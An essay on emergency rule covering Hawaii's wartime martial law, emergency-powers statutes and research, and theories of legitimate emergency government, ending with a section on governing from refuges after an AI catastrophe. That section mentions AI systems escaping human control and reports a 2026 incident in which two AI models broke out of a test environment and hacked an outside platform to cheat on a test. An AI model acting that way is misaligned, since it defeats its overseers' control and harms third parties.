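No president is known to have signed a PEAD, so the best guide to what such a document might do is the record of emergency rule under other orders. The closest American case is Hawaii in the Second World War, where the army took over the whole territory within hours of an attack and kept much of its power for almost three years.

### Martial law in Hawaii

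On December 7, 1941, hours after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Governor Joseph Poindexter suspended habeas corpus and declared martial law in Hawaii. The federal statute governing Hawaii, then a territory, let him do both after an invasion, until the president could decide. Poindexter went further and asked the commanding general to exercise all the powers of the governor and the territory's judges. Army lawyers had planned for martial law before the attack, so Hawaii is also a test of emergency rule prepared in advance.

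Franklin Roosevelt approved martial law in Hawaii within two days of its declaration, in reply to a two-sentence telegram that did not mention the courts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946) quotes a trial judge's finding that officials in Washington did not receive the text of the proclamation until 1943, and that Roosevelt might never have seen it. A president who relies on the summary and cover sheet of a PEAD could also approve an order without knowing everything it does.

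The general named himself military governor and closed the courts on December 8. Military tribunals replaced them. The tribunals did not have to follow the rules of evidence, nobody could appeal directly to a civilian court, and they could impose the death penalty. They tried tens of thousands of cases, mostly for breaches of army orders on matters such as curfews and traffic. Some sentences required people to buy war bonds or give blood.

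Under those orders, the army imposed a nightly blackout, fingerprinted residents and made them carry identity cards. Censors read the mail, and newspapers needed the army's permission to publish. The army also froze wages and barred many workers from leaving their employers, and a worker who stayed away from an essential job could go to jail. The reason given in one general order was that the islands' workers and economic resources had to be under "a single ultimate control".

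Military rule loosened as the danger receded, but much more slowly.

| Date | The Pacific war | Military rule in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | The army closes the courts, but lets places of amusement reopen on December 24 |
| January–February 1942 | Japan advances across the Pacific | Courts hear some civil cases as "agents of the Military Governor"; bars may sell liquor again |
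| June 1942 | The United States wins the Battle of Midway | Courts still cannot hold criminal jury trials |
| March 1943 | Japan has lost Guadalcanal | Courts regain most cases, but not breaches of military orders |
| August 1943 | American forces prepare an offensive in the Central Pacific | The army bans petitions for habeas corpus |
| October 1944 | American forces land in the Philippines | Roosevelt ends martial law |

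The ban on petitions arose from a dispute between General Robert Richardson and Delbert Metzger, a federal judge in Honolulu. Metzger ordered Richardson to produce two detained citizens and fined him $5,000 for contempt when he refused. Richardson then made it an offense for anyone to file a habeas petition or for a judge to accept one. The two sides later settled, and Roosevelt pardoned the general.

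### The ruling in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*

Two civilians eventually challenged the tribunals in the Supreme Court. Military police arrested Harry White, a stockbroker, in August 1942 on a charge of embezzling another civilian's stock. A tribunal denied him a jury and his lawyer time to prepare. Five days after his arrest, it sentenced him to five years in prison, later reduced to four. A tribunal sentenced Lloyd Duncan, a shipfitter at the navy yard, to six months in prison for fighting with two marine sentries in February 1944, when the ordinary courts were again holding criminal trials.

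Metzger ordered Duncan's release in April 1944. According to History News Network's *The Tyrannical History of Military Tribunals for Civilians*, the army's side had by then begun to argue that martial law was necessary because 150,000 Japanese Americans of supposedly doubtful loyalty lived in Hawaii. The army won in the appeals court.

In February 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for both men, six to two. Hugo Black wrote for the majority that when Congress allowed "martial law" in Hawaii, it had not meant to let soldiers replace civilian courts that could still operate. Chief Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result because the army had let crowds gather in bars and cinemas since early 1942, and he could not see how a jury trial was more dangerous.

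The army's case had some merit, since its commanders testified that a surprise carrier raid remained possible until well into 1944. But Frank Murphy pointed out in a separate opinion that no act of sabotage or espionage by anyone of Japanese descent in Hawaii was recorded after the attack. He also noted that the federal court there had been open and that Congress had given it power to punish breaches of military orders. The army could therefore have kept its curfew and left the trials to civilian judges.

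Harold Burton dissented, warning against judging commanders by hindsight. He asked whether the Court would have released the two men in 1942 or 1944, while the war was still being fought. He was defending the army, but his point is also the best reason not to rely on the courts. The ruling came sixteen months after martial law had ended. By then, Duncan's sentence would have run out long before, and White's would have had about six months left.

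*Duncan* was also a narrow ruling that interpreted one statute about one territory. The government had stopped defending the suspension of habeas corpus, so the justices never decided whether the suspension was valid or how long it could have lasted.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

Emergency rule had worse results on the West Coast, where all three branches of government took part, than in Hawaii, where the army kept judges out for as long as it could. On February 19, 1942, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which named no group but let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they designated. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, roughly two thirds of them citizens, and the government held most of them in inland camps.

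The order was public, and a month later Congress made it a crime to disobey the commanders. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans in 1943. In December 1944 it upheld their removal, six to three, in *Korematsu v. United States*, with Robert Jackson dissenting. Under the test that Jackson set out eight years later in the steel seizure case, the president's claim to authority was at its strongest because he was acting with Congress.

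The checks failed partly because legislators and judges relied on the army for the facts. Justice Department lawyers had learned that some of the army's claims about spying and signaling to enemy ships were false, but they did not plainly tell the Supreme Court. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction on that ground in 1983. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted $20,000 to each surviving internee. Prejudice also contributed to the failure, and better information might not have overcome it.

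Hawaii is strong evidence that the removal was unnecessary. People of Japanese descent made up about a third of its civilian population and lived much closer to the fighting, yet the army interned only around 2,000 of them, partly because the islands depended on their labor. In the legal dispute, the army still defended its tribunals as protection against Japanese Americans, although Duncan and White were both white, as the Densho Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* points out.

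This history shows the limits of disclosing PEADs. A committee that read a draft detention order could judge whether it was lawful, but not, in advance, the claims about danger that a president would make when signing it.

### How national emergencies begin and end

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after finding that declarations from 1933, 1950, 1970 and 1971 were still in force. The act requires the president to publish each declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes that officials will use. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice to Congress and the public and can be done indefinitely. Both chambers are supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but they have mostly ignored that duty.

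The act's main safeguard was meant to be a vote of both chambers, which the president could not veto. After the Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority now needed to override a veto "effectively insurmountable".

In the most prominent test of Congress's power to end an emergency, both chambers voted in 2019 to end the one Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but only because Joe Biden signed it.

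House leaders have also avoided votes. The act lets members force a vote within a set number of calendar days, but in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies.

About fifty national emergencies were in force in 2026. Most support economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The number is therefore a poor measure of how much emergency power a president is using at home.

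Diamond tried to measure that by counting executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", leaving out those based on the main sanctions law. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any earlier president this century had issued in four or eight years. He was on pace for six and a half times the average for a presidential term. The count is crude because it treats minor and sweeping orders alike and misses some important actions, such as deportations under the Alien Enemies Act. But the increase is too large for those flaws to explain.

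Diamond's clearest example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on January 20, 2025, and renewed a year later. Agencies cited a claimed energy shortage to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was also blocking wind farms. A president can unlock nearly 100 statutory powers just by declaring an emergency, and courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency is real. Judges have been more willing to review what officials do next. One blocked Trump's use of the National Guard in Oregon after finding that his account of conditions there was "simply untethered" to the facts.

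### The tariff ruling and the ARTICLE ONE Act

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to tariffs. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents normally use for sanctions. On February 20, 2026, the justices ruled that the law does not authorize tariffs. They did not decide whether there was an emergency, so a president can still declare one on weak grounds and use the powers that the statutes grant.

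Trump replaced the tariffs the same day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026), he imposed a 10 percent global tariff under a 1974 trade law and then said he would raise it to 15 percent, the most that law allows. The law let him act at once, but the new tariffs would expire after 150 days unless Congress voted to extend them. Under IEEPA, he had claimed the power to set any rate for any length of time, and importers had paid those tariffs for about a year before the final ruling.

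The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would apply a deadline of this kind to most national emergencies. In the June 8 draft, written for the Texas Republican Chip Roy, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it. Congress would also have to approve each specific power and vote again every year. A president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. The bill would also prevent committees from holding up an approval resolution and limit debate in the Senate, so that opponents could not end an emergency just by delaying the vote.

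Today 34 senators can keep an emergency going by sustaining the president's veto of a resolution to end it. Under the bill, a majority in either chamber could end an emergency by refusing to approve it.

Two exceptions weaken the proposal. The first would keep the present rules for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. That would spare Congress dozens of routine votes on sanctions, but it would also have exempted emergencies like the ones behind the tariffs. The second applies when an attack or other emergency leaves Congress "physically unable to convene", and would start the 30 days only when Congress next met. This is reasonable for the first weeks after a nuclear strike, but it sets no outer limit. The bill also covers only statutory powers, so it would not reach a PEAD based on the president's inherent power.

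### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

Other countries declare emergencies often enough for researchers to look for patterns. The most quoted result comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency.

The 75 percent increase is relative. If 2 democracies in 100 would otherwise start to decline in a given year (an illustrative number), it would raise that to 3.5. The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. The two researchers had estimated 59 percent a year earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used the judgments of more than 3,000 experts, who identified 54 cases of serious decline or breakdown, and adjusted for factors such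 as economic development and inequality. Of the declines that coincided with an emergency, 86 percent ended in the collapse of democracy.

Emergencies can coincide with democratic decline without causing it, because governments choose when to declare them. A leader who already intends to jail opponents has more reason to declare an emergency than one who does not. Suppose 10 of 100 governments intend to damage democracy, and all 10 succeed with or without an emergency. Eight of them declare one, as do 20 of the other 90. Democracy then declines in 8 of the 28 countries with an emergency (29 percent) and in 2 of the 72 without one (3 percent). The risk looks about ten times as high under an emergency, even though the emergencies caused none of the decline.

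Turkey shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. After a failed coup in 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss well over 100,000 from their jobs and close independent news organizations. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, his party had been tightening its control of the courts and the press before the coup. The emergency made the purge faster and gave it a legal form, but did not create the intention behind it. The institute found similar patterns in Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea. It chose only countries where democracy had already declined, so its study can show how leaders use emergency powers but not how often those powers lead to decline.

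Comparing emergencies with different causes can reduce this problem. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that natural disaster emergencies were not associated with democratic decline, while emergencies over man-made events at home were. This suggests that declaring an emergency does little harm by itself. But a coup attempt or an uprising can damage a democracy directly, and leaders can exaggerate unrest more easily than an earthquake. Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government.

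*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* concludes, from data on democracies since 1816, that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict. It relies on differences in emergency powers that come from how detailed a country's constitution is, rather than from the threats the country faces. This method works only if detailed constitutions have no other connection with conflict, which is hard to establish across two centuries.

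### Whether broad powers save lives

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether emergency powers help governments protect people, as defenders of those powers usually argue. They used natural disasters, which governments cannot stage. Their data covered up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with as many as 1,511 observations. Each observation was a year in which a disaster affected at least one person in every thousand. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and what powers it then gained. They also took account of income, population and the number of people affected.

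Two economists found that more people died in disasters where constitutions gave the executive more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. The economists suggest that governments use disasters for other purposes, such as silencing critics, and so respond less well.

There are reasons to doubt that the powers themselves caused deaths. The pattern was about the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, and unused powers are unlikely to have caused any. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may simply have worse governments in ways the data do not capture. One estimate also looks implausible because it implies that where emergencies are especially easy to declare, earthquakes and floods kill 15 percent of the people they affect, far more than most such disasters do. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign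 that broad powers save lives, which is still a problem for anyone who defends them on that ground.

In their later book *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt also examined how quickly countries return to normal. Across some 850 emergencies, many countries recovered their earlier level of civil liberties very quickly. Recovery took longer where the executive had gained more power.

Governments also break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers or continued it past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were more likely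 in democracies, possibly because many were using rules written for wars or floods to manage a crisis that lasted for years.

None of these studies covers the situation PEADs were written for, in which an attack has destroyed much of the government. In nearly all the emergencies they include, legislators and judges were alive and could have objected.

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, staff blocked the doors and some soldiers hesitated. Enough members got in to vote, 190 to 0, to end martial law, and Yoon complied within hours. He later lost his office. The vote depended on members being alive and able to gather, because nobody else could have cast it.

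### Taking powers back from governors

In May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. In the United States, governors issued most of the orders that closed businesses and limited gatherings. The usual argument for letting a governor act alone is that some emergencies can't wait for a legislature to debate. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* gives the example of a fire that officials can stop only by tearing down undamaged houses. But governors renewed their pandemic orders for months, while many legislatures were able to meet.

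Legislators in most states proposed limits on governors' emergency powers in 2021, and many became law. In Pennsylvania the legislature had voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state supreme court ruled that Wolf could veto the resolution. Congress faces the same obstacle when it tries to end a president's emergency. In May 2021 Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also end one sooner by a simple majority, which the governor cannot veto. Legislators used the new power within weeks.

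Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days and overrode his veto. In Michigan, the state supreme court struck down the 1945 law Governor Gretchen Whitmer had relied on, and the legislature then repealed it through a citizens' petition, which she could not veto. In New York, legislators from Governor Andrew Cuomo's own party curtailed his pandemic powers. Emergency powers can therefore be withdrawn even when the person holding them objects. Doing so took elected legislatures, working courts and, in Pennsylvania, a statewide vote, all within about a year.

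Some of the new limits could cause trouble in a worse disaster. If an attack kept Pennsylvania's legislature from meeting for a month, the governor's emergency powers would lapse after three weeks, when people might need them most. The ARTICLE ONE Act has the opposite problem, because it would let a president keep the powers for as long as Congress could not meet.

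## What would make emergency rule legitimate

Suppose an attack on Washington kills the president and everyone ahead of the agriculture secretary in the line of succession. She is visiting Iowa, survives, and becomes acting president. Congress cannot meet. That night, she signs a prepared order that lets officials seize food in three damaged states and detain, without a hearing, anyone they suspect of obstructing them. The order has no end date, and she sends it only to the people who must carry it out.

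Calling a ruler legitimate can mean that she holds office lawfully, that people have good reason to obey her, or that they do in fact obey. Lawyers often call these legal, moral and sociological legitimacy, and a ruler can have some of these without the others. A lawfully elected president signed the order behind the removal of Japanese Americans, and nearly all of them complied, but Congress later apologized for the removal. A church committee that shares out grain in a cut-off town holds no public office, but the townspeople may have good reason to follow its rules.

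The secretary's claim to office is valid if the Senate confirmed her before the attack and she meets the Constitution's age and citizenship requirements. That doesn't settle whether anyone should obey this order. People's obedience doesn't settle it either, since they will line up for rations because they are hungry or because soldiers are watching.

### Temporary dictatorship under conditions

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter made the best-known case for emergency rule in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), and applied it to atomic war in an essay the next year. His premise, quoted by Ogden (1949) in *Book Reviews and Notices*, was that democratic institutions suit peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great crisis. He concluded that no government can survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake". He meant dictatorship in the Roman sense,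 a temporary grant of power to save the state.

His argument is hard to dismiss in the secretary's case. People in the damaged states will starve if she waits for a legislature that cannot meet, and she will probably act whether or not a theory permits it. Rossiter wanted rules ready for that moment. Smith and Cotter quote his eleven conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. The state must need the dictatorship to preserve itself and its constitutional order.
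2. Someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it.
3. The government must provide for its end at the start.
4. Officials must follow constitutional or legal requirements when they use emergency powers or reorganize the government.
5. They must not invade any right, or change any procedure, more than the crisis strictly requires.
6. No measure may be permanent in character or effect.
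7. The people who run it must represent every part of the public that wants to defend the constitutional order.
8. Someone must remain answerable for every action.
9. Someone other than the dictator must decide to end it.
10. It must not outlast the crisis.
11. Government must then return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

Rossiter knew that such rules could fail. He wrote that the methods Germany designed to defend the Weimar Republic came to play "a considerable part in its destruction". The Weimar constitution let parliament cancel the president's emergency measures, but it also let the president dissolve parliament. When parliament cancelled President Hindenburg's measures in July 1930, he dissolved it and issued a similar decree days later.

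It is also hard to test whether a dictatorship is necessary. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *G.R. No. 171396* (2006) quotes the same eleven conditions in a ruling on President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo's proclamation of a national emergency. The court accepted that she was justified in calling on the army, partly because her challengers offered nothing to refute the government's account of a military plot. After an attack, people outside the government would find it even harder to refute such an account.

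The condition that emergency rule must not outlast the crisis assumes that the crisis has a clear end. Quirk, who introduced a later edition of Rossiter's book, warned that the war on terror was open-ended, unlike Rossiter's examples (cited in Trivino and Pulma, 2025). Quirk feared that a government might lose the will to resume its normal duties "by default, rather than design". Contaminated land and broken supply lines could also prolong an emergency for years.

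Smith and Cotter thought Rossiter had misdescribed the problem, because "dictatorship" implies suspending constitutional government, and Britain and the United States had got through depression and world war without doing that. They wanted a government that was limited but not weak, one that could hold very large powers if it followed legal procedures and answered to the governed. The Spectator (1948) similarly complained that Rossiter wanted to make American emergency rule more dictatorial as well as more constitutional.

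These critics give the better account of the crises they studied. But Congress and Parliament could meet throughout those crises, so those cases do not show what a government should do when the legislature it answers to is gone.

### Votes that become harder to win

Another political scientist, Frederick Watkins, had pointed out that a legislative majority that supports the government is unlikely to supervise it. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, tried to solve this by requiring larger majorities over time to extend emergency powers, so that the government would soon need its opponents' votes.

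| Stage | Approval needed | How long it lasts | Votes needed if all 435 House members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | At most one week if the legislature is in session, two if not | None |
| First vote | Simple majority | Two or three months | 218 |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months | 261 |
| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months | 305 |
| Each later vote | 80 percent | Two months | 348 |

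By about the eighth month, 88 representatives could end an emergency by refusing to renew it. Extending martial law in Hawaii would have required an 80 percent vote for most of its almost three years. A president could not get around the schedule by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, because the vote needed for a new one would fall only gradually, from 80 percent to 70 after two months, and then continue falling in steps.

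Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the investigation. Its members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the majority would pick each chair from three opposition nominees. The committees would see every document immediately and report before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, another opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish its findings.

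The scheme's main attraction is its effect on how presidents and legislators behave. A president who will need opposition votes in two months has a reason to use emergency powers with restraint now. Legislators who are afraid to vote against an emergency in the first week can vote against it later, after supporting it once or twice. Ackerman expected some of the people arrested at the start to be innocent, and did not think judges could be relied on to prevent this.

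The law professor David Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that procedure cannot make it right to lock up people whom officials have no particular reason to suspect. This seems correct. The detainees would not have agreed to the secretary's detentions even if a vote of 348 to 87 showed that the opposition had. The rising threshold also assumes that support fades because the danger does. If that assumption is wrong, a determined minority could stop food rationing while people were still hungry.

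Ackerman designed the plan for terrorist attacks that cause panic without threatening the state's survival. He set aside the case of an attack that destroys Congress, but wrote in a footnote that a constitution needs special arrangements for it, such as Germany's Joint Committee.

Ackerman took some inspiration from the Roman Republic. One of its two consuls named a dictator but could not name himself, and the dictator's term could not exceed six months. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none broke the time limit. Lebovitz, in *Dictatorship in the American Founding*, found that Americans experimented with Roman-style emergency rule during the Revolutionary War but left it out of the Constitution, mainly because they thought it ill-suited to modern government and only secondarily because they feared concentrated power.

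### Breaking the law and admitting it

Rossiter and Ackerman both wanted the law to provide for emergencies. The English philosopher John Locke had accepted in the seventeenth century that it sometimes cannot, because legislators cannot foresee everything and may be too slow to act. He therefore gave the executive a "prerogative", the "Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and sometimes against one. He thought the people silently consent to such acts when they serve the public good. If a ruler abuses the power, the people have no judge on earth and can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means revolt.

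Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, kept Locke's idea that officials may have to break the law but rejected his reliance on the public's silent consent. Under Gross's proposal, officials must say openly what they did and that it was illegal. The public or its representatives then decide, case by case, whether to ratify the act or let the courts punish the official, who remains at risk until they decide.

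Gross tests this on the case of a suspect who the police are certain has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and who will not say where. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, but he expects the police to torture the suspect anyway. He separates the question of whether torture is practical in such a case from whether it is wrong. An official who does what the emergency requires can still owe the victim compensation and have to answer to the public.

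His best historical example is George Little, a navy captain who seized a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, during hostilities with France. Congress had authorized seizing vessels sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered vessels sailing from them, as the *Flying Fish* was. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him. Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine after ignoring a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans in 1815 and imprisoning the judge who issued it, and Congress took 29 years to repay him.

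Gross's main argument is that stretching the law to allow an emergency act changes the law even after the emergency ends. Judges later cite the decision that allowed the act, and officials get used to the power. If everyone agrees that the act was illegal, it creates no legal authority for similar acts in the future.

In a passage that Smith and Cotter quote, Machiavelli warned that even when leaders break the law for good purposes, the habit of breaking it remains, and others will use the same excuse for bad purposes. He wanted a republic to have a legal remedy ready for every emergency. Locke also saw that a bad ruler might inherit powers that the public had tolerated in a good one.

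The threat of punishment has also weakened. Gross conceded that the government now almost always pays when a court holds a federal official liable. In 2024, in *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts and at least presumptive immunity for the rest. A president can also pardon the subordinates who carried out an order. Gross counted pardons among the ways to soften the legal consequences, but a pardon from the president who gave the order hardly reflects the public's judgment.

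### Whether law restrains rulers at all

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the situation in which normal law stops applying. Nobody can list every possible emergency in advance, so someone has to judge whether a given situation is one. Schmitt concluded that law cannot ultimately bind that person. Loevy writes in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment* that many later accounts of emergency echo his skepticism.

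Schmitt was less absolute a few years later. His encyclopedia article *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 1926) distinguished a provisional dictator, who acts under an existing constitution, from a revolutionary one, who rules to create a new state. A revolutionary party decides for itself when the people are free to choose. While a constitution is in effect, he wrote, only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable, however extensive the dictator's powers.

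Schmitt was right that emergencies require judgment, but one person doesn't have to make every judgment. One body can decide whether an emergency exists, another can decide how long it lasts, and a court can decide what officials may do to a prisoner. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and the National Assembly overruled him within hours.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reached a milder version of the skeptical conclusion in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argued that Congress and the courts lack the speed and information to manage a crisis, and usually give the executive broad powers or defer to it, as they did after September 11, 2001, and in the 2008 financial crisis. Presidents still hold back because they fear voters. In an article about the argument, Vermeule compared a modern president to the Tudor monarchs, whom the threat of a public backlash restrained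 far more than the law did. A president can also earn trust, for example by appointing members of the other party.

This argument fits much of the record of emergency rule. But it means that a president can safely do whatever the public wants to an unpopular minority, and in 1942 most Americans favored removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Public opinion also depends on law more than the argument allows. Voters can't object to an order or punish the president for it unless people are free to publish it and elections take place on time.

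Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can act both quickly and thoughtfully in an emergency if they do their thinking beforehand. Someone trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, can begin without debating what to do. Small Canadian communities have agreed on what each will do for the others in a disaster, and Switzerland built shelters for its whole population. Scarry regarded the requirement that Congress declare war as a similar procedure, which forces a country to deliberate when its leaders would rather not.

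Officials have sometimes rehearsed the plans behind PEADs, as people do in Scarry's examples, but the public has no part in the rehearsal. A resident of Iowa who first heard of a food plan from an armed official would not know what the official could take or what receipt to ask for. Practicing the plan beforehand would teach them both. The weakness of Scarry's approach is that people may practice for the wrong disaster. Practice also works best when everyone wants the same result, as they do around a heart attack patient, and helps less when they disagree about whom to arrest.

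### The secretary's order under each theory

The theories give the secretary quite different advice. None of the writers considered this exact order, so the table applies their reasoning to it.

| Theory | Seizing food | Detention without a hearing | What she must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossiter | Allowed if necessary | Allowed only if nothing milder would work | Set an end and let others decide when it comes |
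| Ackerman | Allowed for up to two weeks | Allowed briefly, with decent treatment | Win a vote and open her files to the opposition |
| Locke | Allowed if it serves the public | The same | Nothing, unless people revolt |
| Gross | Perhaps necessary, even if illegal | Illegal, and the public may refuse to excuse it | Publish the order, admit the illegality and accept the verdict |
| Schmitt | Hers to decide | Hers to decide | Nothing that law can enforce |
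| Scarry | Allowed under a plan that people know and have practiced | Very hard to justify | Bring others into the decision |
| Posner and Vermeule | Expected of an executive | Possible, at a political price | Keep the public's confidence |

Most of these theorists would not let the secretary decide when her own powers end. Rossiter explicitly required that someone else decide, Ackerman gave the decision to legislators, and Scarry would share it. Gross left the final judgment to the public, and Posner and Vermeule relied on voters to impose a limit, though neither theory fixes a date. Schmitt is the clear exception, and Locke is nearly another because he provided no judge short of revolution.

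They disagree more about secrecy. Ackerman could accept an order that only an opposition-led committee had read. For Gross, an unpublished order has no legitimacy, because people cannot ratify an order they have not heard of. Secrecy is also a problem for Posner and Vermeule, because it removes the one restraint they trust.

### If nobody is left to judge her

Ackerman's percentages could still be applied in a very small House, but they would no longer serve their purpose. If five members survived, three could approve the emergency, and at the 80 percent stage any two could end it. If all five belonged to the secretary's party, there would be no opposition to run the committees. A substitute body therefore needs members from more than one party, chosen before the attack. Rossiter's conditions have the same gap because they require someone other than the dictator to end the dictatorship. A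 country that has not named that person or body in advance may have to improvise with governors and surviving judges.

Gross's theory handles a delay better than the others because ratification comes afterward anyway. The secretary could record every seizure and arrest and submit the record to the next elected Congress. But ratification can take decades, as it did in Jackson's case, which took 29 years, and she would have a strong motive to postpone electing the Congress that would judge her. The theory also offers much more to a farmer who is owed money for grain than to a prisoner, because people in detention cannot wait for a verdict.

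Posner and Vermeule rely on public opinion to restrain a president, but without newspapers, networks or polls, it would rest only on what people heard from neighbors and government broadcasts. The remaining check would be refusal to cooperate. A governor might keep the state's trucks, or soldiers might decline to make arrests. Such refusals can restrain a ruler, but they can also stop food deliveries, and they favor whichever group has the most guns.

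Scarry's procedures exist in people's memories and habits, so they could outlast the buildings where legislators met. That helps only if people practiced them before the attack. Schmitt's theory relies on no institution, so an attack would weaken it the least, but it would also be the least useful. If a general in Colorado announced that he, and not the secretary, would decide on the exception, Schmitt's definition would identify the sovereign only after one of them had won.

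On the first night, the secretary could still publish the order, drop the detentions, and require a receipt for every sack of grain. She could also write an end date into the order, so that the powers would lapse without a vote and a sheriff with a copy could see that they had expired.

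## Government from refuges after an AI catastrophe

The agriculture secretary in Iowa could still meet governors, talk to farmers and publish her orders. After an AI catastrophe, a successor might be in a bunker with a few hundred people, unable to reach anyone else because officials had deliberately shut down the networks. Some researchers have studied how people could survive in such a place, and others have planned how governments should respond if AI systems escape human control. Very little of this work covers who would govern afterward.

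### What the refuge literature proposes

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead described building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilization recover in ways that other survivors could not. He found few catastrophes in which the people inside would both survive and make that difference to recovery. He classed runaway AI as "overkill", because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying the people inside.

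A refuge government is worth planning only for cases where people manage to contain the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control is impossible from cases where it is extremely costly. In a costly case, officials might shut down power and networks across whole countries, and many people would survive outside any refuge.

Beckstead thought a refuge might be more useful in a social collapse like that. It would hold only a tiny share of the surviving people, food and skills, but its occupants might be the only well-organized group with all three. His paper doesn't cover who would lead that group or what it would owe to people outside.

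He also pointed out that in a global famine, a secret and well-stocked refuge might survive because outsiders could not demand a share of its food. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) also recommends secrecy, to protect a refuge from "post-catastrophe outsider populations". Its summary lists nine other desirable qualities, including self-sufficiency, enough founders to repopulate the world and pleasant living conditions, but no method of making decisions. Secrecy makes sense for keeping a small group alive but suits a government badly, because people cannot question rulers whose location and food stocks they know nothing about.

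Some later proposals avoid the problem by treating whole societies as refuges. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* studied China and Western Australia during COVID-19. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2023) looked for island nations that could survive and help rebuild civilization elsewhere. Those places already have governments, which would presumably continue, but an island government would have no authority over surviving Americans.

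### Whether an AI emergency is an "enemy attack"

If Washington stopped functioning, state legislatures might have the clearest authority to act, but most of their continuity provisions apply only after an "enemy attack". Kevin Frazier wrote in *States need to define emergency* that voters had only a catastrophic nuclear attack in mind. "Emergency" therefore probably meant only nuclear war, and "enemy" only another nation state. Courts have rarely interpreted the provisions and have generally deferred to legislatures, so in most states legislators would decide for themselves whether an event counted as an enemy attack.

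That history would exclude most AI emergencies. A foreign government's cyberattack using AI might be close enough to count, but a company's system that escaped by accident would have no human enemy behind it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

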